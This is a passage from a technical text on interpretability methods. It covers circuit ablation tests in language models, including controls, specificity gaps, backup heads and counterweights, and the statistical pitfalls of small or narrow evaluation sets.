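$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the control ablated} - \text{accuracy with the circuit ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

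Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right, 75% with the control ablated and 30% with the circuit ablated. The circuit's necessity is (75 − 30)/90, or 50%. If ablating the control had lowered accuracy to 35%, the circuit's necessity would be only (35 − 30)/90, or about 6%, and the fall from 90% to 30% would be almost no evidence that the model needs this circuit in particular.

Comparing the circuit with random sets of the same size is essential in small models, because they have few spare components. OLMo-2-1B has 272 heads and MLP blocks in total. Li and Subramani tested two late checkpoints of it on a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, on which the model scored 93% to 98%. Ablating a large circuit lowered this to 28–30%, but ablating equally large random sets lowered it to 38–63%. With smaller circuits, the random sets did as much damage as the circuit. The damage also varies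 between random sets, so a single set is a weak comparison.

Sometimes no matched control exists. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the circuit that one search found for addition contains about 24 of them, which leaves only two for a control. Ablating a smaller control, or one that fills the gap with attention heads, will probably do less damage than ablating a true match and make the circuit look more necessary than it is.

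### Parts that every task needs

A random control can also mislead because some parts matter to almost everything a model does, and a random set will usually contain fewer of them than a circuit found by searching for large effects. Ablating the circuit then does more damage than ablating the control on every task, including unrelated ones. To detect this, the experimenter has to ablate other tasks' circuits too. Li and Subramani define the specificity gap for a task as the accuracy lost when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost on that task when they ablate the other tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit does about as much harm, on average, as ablating the task's own.

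They measured this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, identifying the indirect object, the colour questions, and easy and difficult science exam questions. For each task they used 1,000 prompts to find the circuit and 200 others to score it. Two automated searches, EAP-IG and RelP, estimated each part's effect from gradients instead of ablating it. The circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts, and they tested it by setting those parts to zero.

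| Circuit made of | Search | Share of a prompt's top parts that recur (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 |

The top row shows why a matched random control is not enough. These circuits are consistent across inputs, and ablating them does far more damage than ablating random parts, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much harm. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is 13 to 14 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

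The overlap between circuits explains most of this. On average, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks share 56% of their combined parts, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task share only 23%. The search method therefore predicts a circuit's contents better than the task does.

Neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent across prompts. If a neuron must appear in three quarters of the prompts, instead of half, to count as recurring, the share of a prompt's top neurons that recur falls below 2%. Learned features showed the same trade-off in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried them. They were about as specific as neurons, and 17% of a prompt's top features recurred, compared with 9% of its top neurons.

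Indirect-object identification was an exception. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. One likely reason is that a neuron circuit contains no attention heads, which do most of the work on this task in GPT-2 small. The feature experiment in Gemma 2 2B suggests another. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features which select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, the failed necessity test is a false negative that has nothing to do with backups. The averaging across prompts discarded the parts that mattered. (The true-or-false expressions also gave low necessity, but four of the five models got only 57% to 72% of them right,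 which leaves little accuracy to lose.)

Setting activations to zero could have caused the lack of specificity by breaking the model in the same way whichever circuit was ablated. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the tests with mean-ablation, which replaces each part's activation with its average at that token position over corrupted prompts for the task. The specificity gaps rose only to 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and to 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks and at least 0.80 for neurons.

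Li and Subramani also tested whether the parts that overlapping circuits don't share are specific to their own task. For each pair of tasks, they separated the parts common to both circuits from the parts that only one used, and ablated each group alone. Ablating the common parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. For addition, ablating the exclusive parts removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A circuit of heads and MLP blocks can therefore be specific to its task, but in this study only one of the six was.

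### Shared parts as reusable machinery

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where the heads attended on 16 prompts from each task. One head sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, a common pattern known as an attention sink. Another sent 74% of its attention to the body, much of it to task-relevant tokens, such as the digits in addition or the names in the indirect-object task. The third divided its attention between the marker and the body.

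Li and Subramani raise the possibility that a model learns general operations, such as finding the relevant item in a prompt, and uses them in many tasks. The head that picks out digits and names supports this idea. Such reuse might even help the model generalise, and a component shared between two tasks can still be part of a good explanation of each.

The reply works as a defence of the claim that the circuit is necessary for the task, since a circuit can be necessary for one task and for others too. It also works for an account of the mechanism, provided the account explains what the shared part does in general and what makes it produce the right behaviour on this task. It doesn't support the claim that someone could remove only one ability by removing its circuit, because other abilities would be lost too.

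Overlap between two circuits does not show that the tasks use the same method. Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, which makes overlap alone poor evidence. A shared part might perform a step common to both tasks, or it might only keep the residual stream in a usable state. Swapping in the part's activation from a paired prompt could help show which it does. If the part carries the relevant digit or name, the model's answer should move towards the one that fits the other prompt. If it only keeps the residual stream usable, the swap should change little, even though zeroing the part severely damages performance.

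Some of the overlap may come from unrelated features sitting in the same MLP block, since a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Two tasks can then depend on the same block without sharing any computation, and the experimenter needs to ablate units smaller than the block to tell them apart.

### How backup heads hide a circuit

The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are the first well-documented cause of a false negative. *Conditional Co-Ablation* remeasured their effect in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

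Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a small model to show that an ablation with no effect has two very different explanations. Let $u$ be the input, let the first part output $x = u$, and let a later part add $f$, so that the result is

$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

If the later part erases the first part's output $x$, then $f = -x$ and the result $x + f$ is always 0. If the later part is a backup, $f$ is 0 when $x$ has its normal value $u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, so the result is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero changes the result in neither case, even though the first part produces the result on every ordinary run in the backup case and never affects it in the erasure case.

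Ablating the later part distinguishes erasure from a backup. With erasure, the result jumps from 0 to $u$. With a backup, the result doesn't change until the experimenter also removes the first part. Ablating one part at a time would therefore miss both the first part and its backup, as with the parallel paths discussed earlier.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the compensation after an ablation to normalisation, which rescales the remaining signals, and part to a few late MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises that study as concluding that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Ablating that head's input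 weakens the suppression, which also looks like repair.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent backups are later parts that oppose the circuit in every ordinary run, in proportion to its signal, rather than parts that switch on when the circuit is ablated. Suppose a circuit adds 4 to the logit difference and a later part subtracts half of whatever the circuit adds, leaving a total of 2. Ablating the circuit also ends the subtraction, so the total falls to 0, a loss of 2 instead of 4. Half of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no part has taken over the circuit's job.

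To test this, they needed more than the two states "present" and "ablated". They took four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, asked them whether factual statements were true or false, and located one or two neurons per model that carry slightly over half of the effect. They then varied the signal in those neurons along a scale, $\lambda$. A value of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither. Their claim is that the contribution $E$ of a later direction (a neuron or a similar unit) follows a straight line between −1 and 1:

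$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. A counterweight has a negative slope. A backup that switches on past some threshold would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ explained 65% to 91% of the variation in results at two new values, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues note that some other smooth curve might fit too. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

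The scale also shows another problem with zero-ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The midpoint is 2, so mean-ablation with equal numbers of each gives $\lambda = 0$ and removes the neuron's evidence. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which inserts evidence for "false" twice as strong as a false statement normally provides. Every counterweight responds to that evidence, so the measured repair depends partly on the replacement value.

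On this account, a backup head need not switch on when the circuit is ablated. A head whose own contribution is 1.2 and whose slope is −0.6 supports the right answer throughout, adding 0.6 in the intact model and 1.2 when the circuit's signal is gone. Earlier work explains the response differently, but under either explanation it can hide a real loss in a necessity test. The evidence for a single law is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since the main experiments used one task and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not follow the law.

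Opposition between parts does seem to be normal in recent models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added, and interventions showed that the reversal grew with the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also remove some of the opposition to it. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, the model in which researchers have studied backup heads most closely, so compensation may not work the same way in other models.

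### Comparing direct with total effects

Experimenters can spot a false negative more easily if they measure a circuit's contribution before removing it. The residual stream is a sum, so they can calculate each part's direct contribution to the logit difference from the intact run, holding the final normalisation fixed. The total effect is how far the logit difference falls after the ablation. If the parts directly contributed 2 and the logit difference falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has offset 1.5.

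Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, turn this into exact accounting for heads that copy the right name in the indirect-object task:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. $R$ is the release of suppression by heads that normally oppose the answer, $B$ is the net response of the other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. The release of suppression supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. The counterweight and backup explanations are therefore each partly right.

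They then compared six Pythia models, ablating enough heads in each to remove the same direct contribution. The smallest and largest gave opposite results.

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Fall in the logit difference | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

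In the small model, removing heads that supported the right answer slightly improved the output, so an ordinary necessity test would have made them look unnecessary. In the large model, the same test would have revealed most of the loss. One reason is that removing the heads released much more suppression in the small model. Other heads also compensated less in the large model. In a related test, their response offset about 80% of the loss that remained after the release in Pythia-410M and about 9% in Pythia-12B.

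Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in OPT, another model family. This evidence suggests that false negatives are most likely in small models, which circuit researchers often use. But selected backup heads still protected the output at every size, so the check is still necessary in larger models.

This comparison suits parts that write directly to the output. It can mislead for the S-inhibition heads, which affect the answer by redirecting the attention of later heads, because such a head can have a large total effect with almost no direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues add that direct readings become less reliable further from the output, which may be why researchers have found compensating parts mainly in late layers.

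### Ablating the circuit together with possible substitutes

To find out which parts compensate, the experimenter can ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the circuit already removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores a candidate by how much the size of its effect grows from the first run to the second. In the following example, the circuit contributes 4 to the logit difference.

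| Candidate | Effect of ablating it in the intact model | Effect of ablating it after the circuit | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup that can supply 2 | None | Falls by 2 | +2 |
| Counterweight that subtracts half of the circuit's signal | Rises by 2 | None | −2 |
| Independent part that always adds 1 | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant part | None | None | 0 |

The size matters here, and the direction would confuse things. Going from a rise of 2 to no change is the same signed shift as going from no change to a fall of 2, so a signed comparison would give the backup and the counterweight identical scores. (The actual method measures changes across all possible next tokens, not just two.)

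As described earlier, this method reliably found the known backup heads under four different replacement values. A matched control showed that its success depended on removing the right heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall disturbance to the output. When they removed those sets instead, the ranking put a known backup head above another head 40% of the time, compared with 94% after removing the name movers and 50% expected from guessing.

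A part can respond to an ablation without being important, so the next step is to test whether its response matters. The experimenter ablates the circuit, freezes the suspected backups at their activations from the intact run, and lets everything else recompute. If the output falls further, the backups' response was supporting it. Freezing the eight known backups removed 0.57 of the logit difference, and freezing the top eight heads from the new ranking removed 0.90. Freezing eight random heads removed 0.27, with wide variation.

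The experimenter can then add the substitutes to the circuit and check whether the circuit responds to losing the name movers as the full model does. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, adding the eight new heads reduced the mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50.

Each substitute ablated along with the circuit removes more of the model and adds general damage, so the comparison should be ablating the circuit plus an equal number of random parts. Measuring the damage on unrelated text also helps. If two candidates can each replace the circuit completely, ablating the circuit with only one of them will still show no effect, and the experimenter has to search again after removing groups of candidates. Restoring clean activations one part at a time on a corrupted prompt can also reveal candidates. Chen and colleagues found that the parallel edges recovered this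 way typically link backup paths for the same function.

The evidence for this kind of search is weaker outside GPT-2 small. Growth agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads completed a copying circuit better than adding random heads. The selected heads also did better than a stronger control, the next most obvious copying heads in each model, in five of the eight.

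### What a sparse model leaves behind

Even in a model designed to be easy to interpret, a circuit can pass a sufficiency test but do poorly on a necessity test. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at each token. This makes the activations sparse, rather than the weights, and pushes each neuron towards a narrow role.

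For each of 16 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues searched for a circuit of up to 50 MLP neurons that preserved the probability of the model's next word when all other MLP neurons were set to zero. Fifteen circuits reached 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12 neurons. The researchers then zeroed the circuit neurons themselves and measured how much of the probability remained.

| Predicted word | Neurons needed to keep 95% | Probability in the full model | Share left after removing them |
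|---|---|---|---|
| better | 10 | 99.7% | 4% |
| eat | 11 | 98.3% | 20% |
| read | 10 | 88.8% | 60% |
| treasure | 12 | 91.7% | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

Korznikov and colleagues interpret the large share of probability left after ablation as a sign of redundant pathways. Redundancy would produce this pattern, since their search can stop once it finds one good pathway to the word. Ablating larger circuits of 20 neurons still left 38% of the probability for "read" and 63% for "mirror".

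But the share of probability left exaggerates the difference between these cases. The full model gives "mirror" odds of about 1,000 to 1, and removing the three neurons cuts them roughly a hundredfold, to about 9 to 1. For "eat", removing eleven neurons cuts the odds by a factor of about 240. The three "mirror" neurons clearly matter, and the prediction remains likely partly because it began so close to certainty. For "read", the odds fall only about sevenfold, so redundancy better explains why that prediction survives.

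The random control in this study is also too weak. Removing 11 random neurons left 99.8% of the probability of "eat", but only about one neuron in a thousand is active at any one token, so most random sets of 11 contain no active neurons. A fair control would draw from neurons that are active on the same prompt. Li and Subramani used a similar control for learned features. To establish redundancy for "read", an experimenter would have to remove its ten neurons and search the remaining active ones for a second route. They would then have to show that removing both routes eliminates the prediction, while removing the first route and as many random active neurons as the second route contains does not.

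## How small evaluation sets give wrong verdicts

Even with a sound ablation and good controls, a circuit's score can be misleading because it comes from a limited set of prompts. Those prompts may happen to be easy, or the researcher may have chosen the circuit because it did well on them. An average can hide what happens on individual prompts, and if the prompts are too alike, several different mechanisms would pass. A larger evaluation set helps with only some of these problems.

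### Sampling error

Suppose a circuit gives the right answer on 20 out of 20 prompts. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^{20}$. The exact 95% interval contains every value of $p$ for which that chance is at least 2.5%, so its lower limit is

$$p = 0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83.$$

A circuit that fails on one prompt in six could get a perfect score on 20 prompts. A perfect score on 200 prompts raises the lower confidence limit on the success rate to 98%. Imperfect scores are just as uncertain.

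| Right answers | Score | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 62% to 97% |
| 200 of 200 | 100% | 98% to 100% |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 90% |

Small sets are especially likely to miss rare failures. If one kind of failure occurs on 2% of inputs, the chance that 20 random prompts include no such failure is $0.98^{20}$, or about two in three. The experimenter needs 149 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and one example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern.

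For a score such as the average logit difference, researchers usually get an interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of the same size from their own prompts, with replacement, and recalculate the score. They repeat this a thousand times or more and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Bootstrapping works badly for a perfect score on a small set. If all 20 answers are right, every redrawn set also scores 100%, so the interval has no width. The exact interval avoids this problem.

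### Choosing the circuit that scored best

The calculation above assumes that the researcher chose the circuit before seeing its score. Suppose instead that a search compares 50 circuits, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and that their successes are independent. Any one of them has only a 1.2% chance of getting 20 out of 20, but the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.8^{20})^{50} \approx 44\%.$$

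The best of the 50 will score about 97% on average. With 200 prompts, it will score about 86%, which is still too high. On new prompts, its expected score is 80% whatever the size of the original set. Real searches compare many more than 50 circuits, but these circuits share parts and so tend to succeed or fail together. This makes the effect smaller than it would be for the same number of independent circuits.

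*Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) describes circuits in a Qwen model for seven tasks about ordered items, such as weekdays, months and musical notes. All seven passed the sufficiency criterion on the prompts used to select them, but only three stayed above 0.80 on held-out prompts. The researchers were right to fix the circuits before the held-out test, but they used its result only as a robustness check, so a low score did not disqualify a circuit from the later experiments.

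The gap can be much larger when a method fits thousands of numbers. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for circuits by linear regression instead of ablation. In one step, they used the 32,768 sparse autoencoder features in the last layer of GPT-2 small, averaged over each sentence's tokens, to predict whether linguists had judged the sentence acceptable. The regression had one coefficient per feature and 8,551 training sentences. With nearly four times as many coefficients as sentences, a regression can often match the training labels even if the features are unrelated to them.

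| Penalty on large coefficients | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.36% | 71.10% |
| Best of the settings tried | 95.70% | 72.77% |
| So strong that almost nothing remains | 70.44% | 69.14% |

About 70% of the sentences in this collection are acceptable, so a predictor that calls every sentence acceptable would be nearly as accurate on the test set as the one with 99.36% training accuracy. The unpenalised predictor had a worse test loss than the almost empty one (1.00 against 0.63), and this loss is higher when mistakes are confident.

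These percentages show how badly a fitted part of a circuit can overfit. They are not sufficiency scores, because the regression predicts human judgements and involves no ablation. Yin and colleagues chose the penalty by its test accuracy, so even 72.77% is slightly inflated. They also measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuits on the training sentences, where overfitting would not show.

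A researcher who tries several metrics, size limits or replacement values and keeps the combination with the best score has also selected on the prompts used for scoring, even if the circuit wasn't found on them. The remedy is to use one set of prompts to find the circuit, a second to make these choices, and a third to score the result once.

### What an average hides

Suppose an evaluation set has three prompts, with the following logit differences.

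| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% | 0.9 |

If we average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 7/8.1, or 86%. If we calculate each prompt's percentage first and then average, it recovers 383%. Writing $m_i$ for the full model's value on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ for the circuit's, we can see where the difference comes from:

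$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j} \cdot \frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

The ratio of averages is also an average of the percentages, but it weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference. Prompt 3 gets a weight of 1.2% in the ratio of averages and 33% in the unweighted average of the percentages.

Neither the 86% nor the 383% describes the circuit well. The circuit recovers 75% on the two prompts where the model has a clear preference, which would fail an 85% threshold. It passes at 86% only because of a prompt on which it prefers the answer far more strongly than the model does. The 383% makes prompt 3 look like a severe failure, although the gap between circuit and model is smallest there.

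Miller and colleagues found this kind of spread in the indirect-object circuit in 2024. The share recovered varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, and a few extreme prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. They argued that a good explanation should have low variance as well as a good average, since otherwise the search may have found a circuit that scores too high on some prompts and too low on others, with the errors happening to cancel out.

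*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives a more reassuring explanation of the extreme scores. It examined subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt, so no circuit had to fit more than one prompt. The scores still varied enormously. On one prompt, the gap between the circuit's effect and the full model's was 20 times the size of the full model's effect. The worst relative errors came mostly from prompts on which the full model's effect was near zero, and the absolute gap tended to be smaller on those prompts. The paper therefore considers this variance largely harmless.

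This explanation accounts well for scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. It is less convincing for the indirect-object circuit, because the middle half of the scores still covered a wide range, even though that range excludes extreme scores. The paper also found that when the model's effect is weak, the most important edges contribute a smaller share of it, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share. Part of the relative error on weak prompts therefore comes from the edges the circuit omits.

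The order of averaging still matters in current work. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates faithfulness for each pair of prompts, averages the results, and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, so a few pairs with tiny denominators could determine the size of the published circuit. Reporting the median and the ratio of averages alongside the average percentage would show whether this happened.

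### Prompts that cannot tell two rules apart

Suppose somebody claims a circuit makes a verb agree with its subject, and tests it on prompts like "The key near the cabinets", where the next word should be "is". Several simpler rules would also predict "is".

| Prompt | Right verb | Agree with the first noun | Plural if the first noun ends in "s" | Always "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key near the cabinets | is | is | is | is |
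| The keys near the cabinet | are | are | are | **is** |
| The children near the cabinet | are | are | **is** | **is** |
| Near the cabinets, the key | is | **are** | **are** | is |

If every test prompt has a singular subject, a circuit that always produces "is" gets a perfect score. Adding plural subjects rules that out, but if every plural ends in "s", the test cannot distinguish grammatical number from spelling. If the subject always comes first, a circuit that ignores grammar and uses the first noun also passes. Ten thousand more prompts with these same patterns would not rule out the spelling or first-noun explanations. A single prompt such as "Near the cabinet, the children" would, because both explanations predict "is" where the correct verb is "are".

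Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how often a circuit found on one variant of a task fails on other variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four common tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to score it. They counted a failure only when the drop in faithfulness exceeded the noise they had estimated by bootstrapping.

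In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. One task gave a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asked what a particular box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on new questions of that kind and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. An ordinary held-out set would have contained only questions about the first item, so it would have missed this drop.

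Not every variation has this effect. All nine pairs for a task about completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that also worked on new subjects and new verbs. Its sufficiency was 83% on the original kind of sentence and 81% to 88% on most altered versions, but not on sentences with an adverb added before the verb. The researchers could tell which variations the circuit covered because they tested each one separately.

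A circuit found from a mixture of all the variants can still combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found one circuit from an equal mixture of addition problems and the box task in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than circuits found for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model clearly used different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit had simply collected edges from both. A broad evaluation set can therefore show that a circuit is sufficient for many kinds of prompt, but not that it works the same way on all of them.

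Other studies suggest that such mixtures are common. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each indirect-object prompt and found several families of circuits. In Pythia-160M, a prompt's family depended mostly on its exact sentence template. In GPT-2 small, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found two groups of agreement templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. That conclusion seems too strong on this evidence, because circuits with different edges can compute the same thing, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts, as in the study of 136 pairs, gives better evidence than comparing edges.

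### Why more prompts from one template do not help

A simple model separates sampling error from narrow coverage. Suppose a circuit's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and results on single prompts vary within a template with a standard deviation of $\sigma_P$. If the experimenter draws $T$ templates at random and tests $n$ prompts from each, the standard error of the average is

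$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Tn}}.$$

Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term. For example, $\sigma_T$ might be 15 percentage points and $\sigma_P$ 40 points. That value of $\sigma_P$ is typical when answers are scored right or wrong and about 80% are right.

| Templates | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 15.0 points |
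| 20 | 1 | 20 | 9.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.5 points |

Twenty prompts from twenty templates are more informative about the whole task than 2,000 prompts from one template. An experimenter who treats those 2,000 prompts as independent will calculate a standard error of only 0.9 points, which is right for that template but far too small for the task. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by bootstrapping with whole templates redrawn instead of single prompts.

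The same reasoning applies to name lists and answer types. Researchers write templates themselves rather than drawing them at random, so even the larger figures may be optimistic about phrasings that nobody thought of.

### How much the discovered circuit varies

The prompts used to find a circuit are a sample too, so a different sample might have produced a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this effect at each stage of a search in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

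They first calculated the exact causal score of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. An edge's score is the change in output when that edge alone carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. The prompts came from the indirect-object task and the "greater-than" task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. When the scores were estimated with edge attribution patching, a much faster method that uses gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

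An average can still be reliable with this much variation. If an edge has a mean score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 0.005. But a search selects edges by comparing thousands of these averages with a cut-off. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this analysis, and small errors can swap edges just above the cut-off with edges just below it.

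To see the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues redrew each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and repeated the full search each time. They searched with EAP-IG, which is more accurate than edge attribution patching. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

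| Model and task | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 66% |

The extreme results in this table are weak evidence. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small may look perfectly stable only because it is tiny, since the same kind of search returned a single edge for that task in the paper's comparison of settings. Two of the Llama circuits disagree with the model on most prompts and should be rejected anyway, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small are more worrying because they usually match the model but still change noticeably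 with the sample.

A redrawn set leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it is a harsher test than a new set of equal size. Mild rewording is a weak test of coverage. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the index was 0.88 between circuits from newly generated datasets and 0.89 between circuits from reworded prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as using a different half of the data, but that renaming the labels of the prompt's fields lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points.

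Changing the search settings had a larger effect than changing the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven reasonable combinations of settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit for the task. The index fell as low as 0.086 on the greater-than task and 0.071 on the indirect-object task. On the indirect-object task, five of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on exactly 69% of prompts, even though they ranged from 3 to 12 edges and often had different edges. This suggests that they were too small to affect the output much, in which case a search has little basis for choosing between them.

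The circuits still overlapped, however. When the researchers varied many settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Seven of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, while the rest varied more.

Better scoring can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a method that weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step between the corrupted and clean prompts. Across samples of 1,000 prompts from the same template, the method's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. The exact scores still vary between prompts. Méloux and colleagues could calculate them only for GPT-2 small, so it is unclear how much of the instability in larger models comes from approximating the scores.

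### What to report instead

A single faithfulness score leaves out most of what a reader needs. The following additions require little beyond more computation.

- **Separate sets.** The report should state how many prompts the researcher used to find the circuit, to choose settings and to score the result, and whether the sets share templates, names or answer types. Some held-out prompts should differ in these respects, with their scores listed separately.
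- **Intervals.** Each score needs a 95% interval, calculated from whole templates if the claim extends beyond the templates tested.
- **The distribution over prompts.** A plot of the circuit's value against the full model's for each prompt shows both the spread and the near-zero denominators. If there is room only for numbers, the median, the middle half and the ratio of averages are a reasonable minimum.
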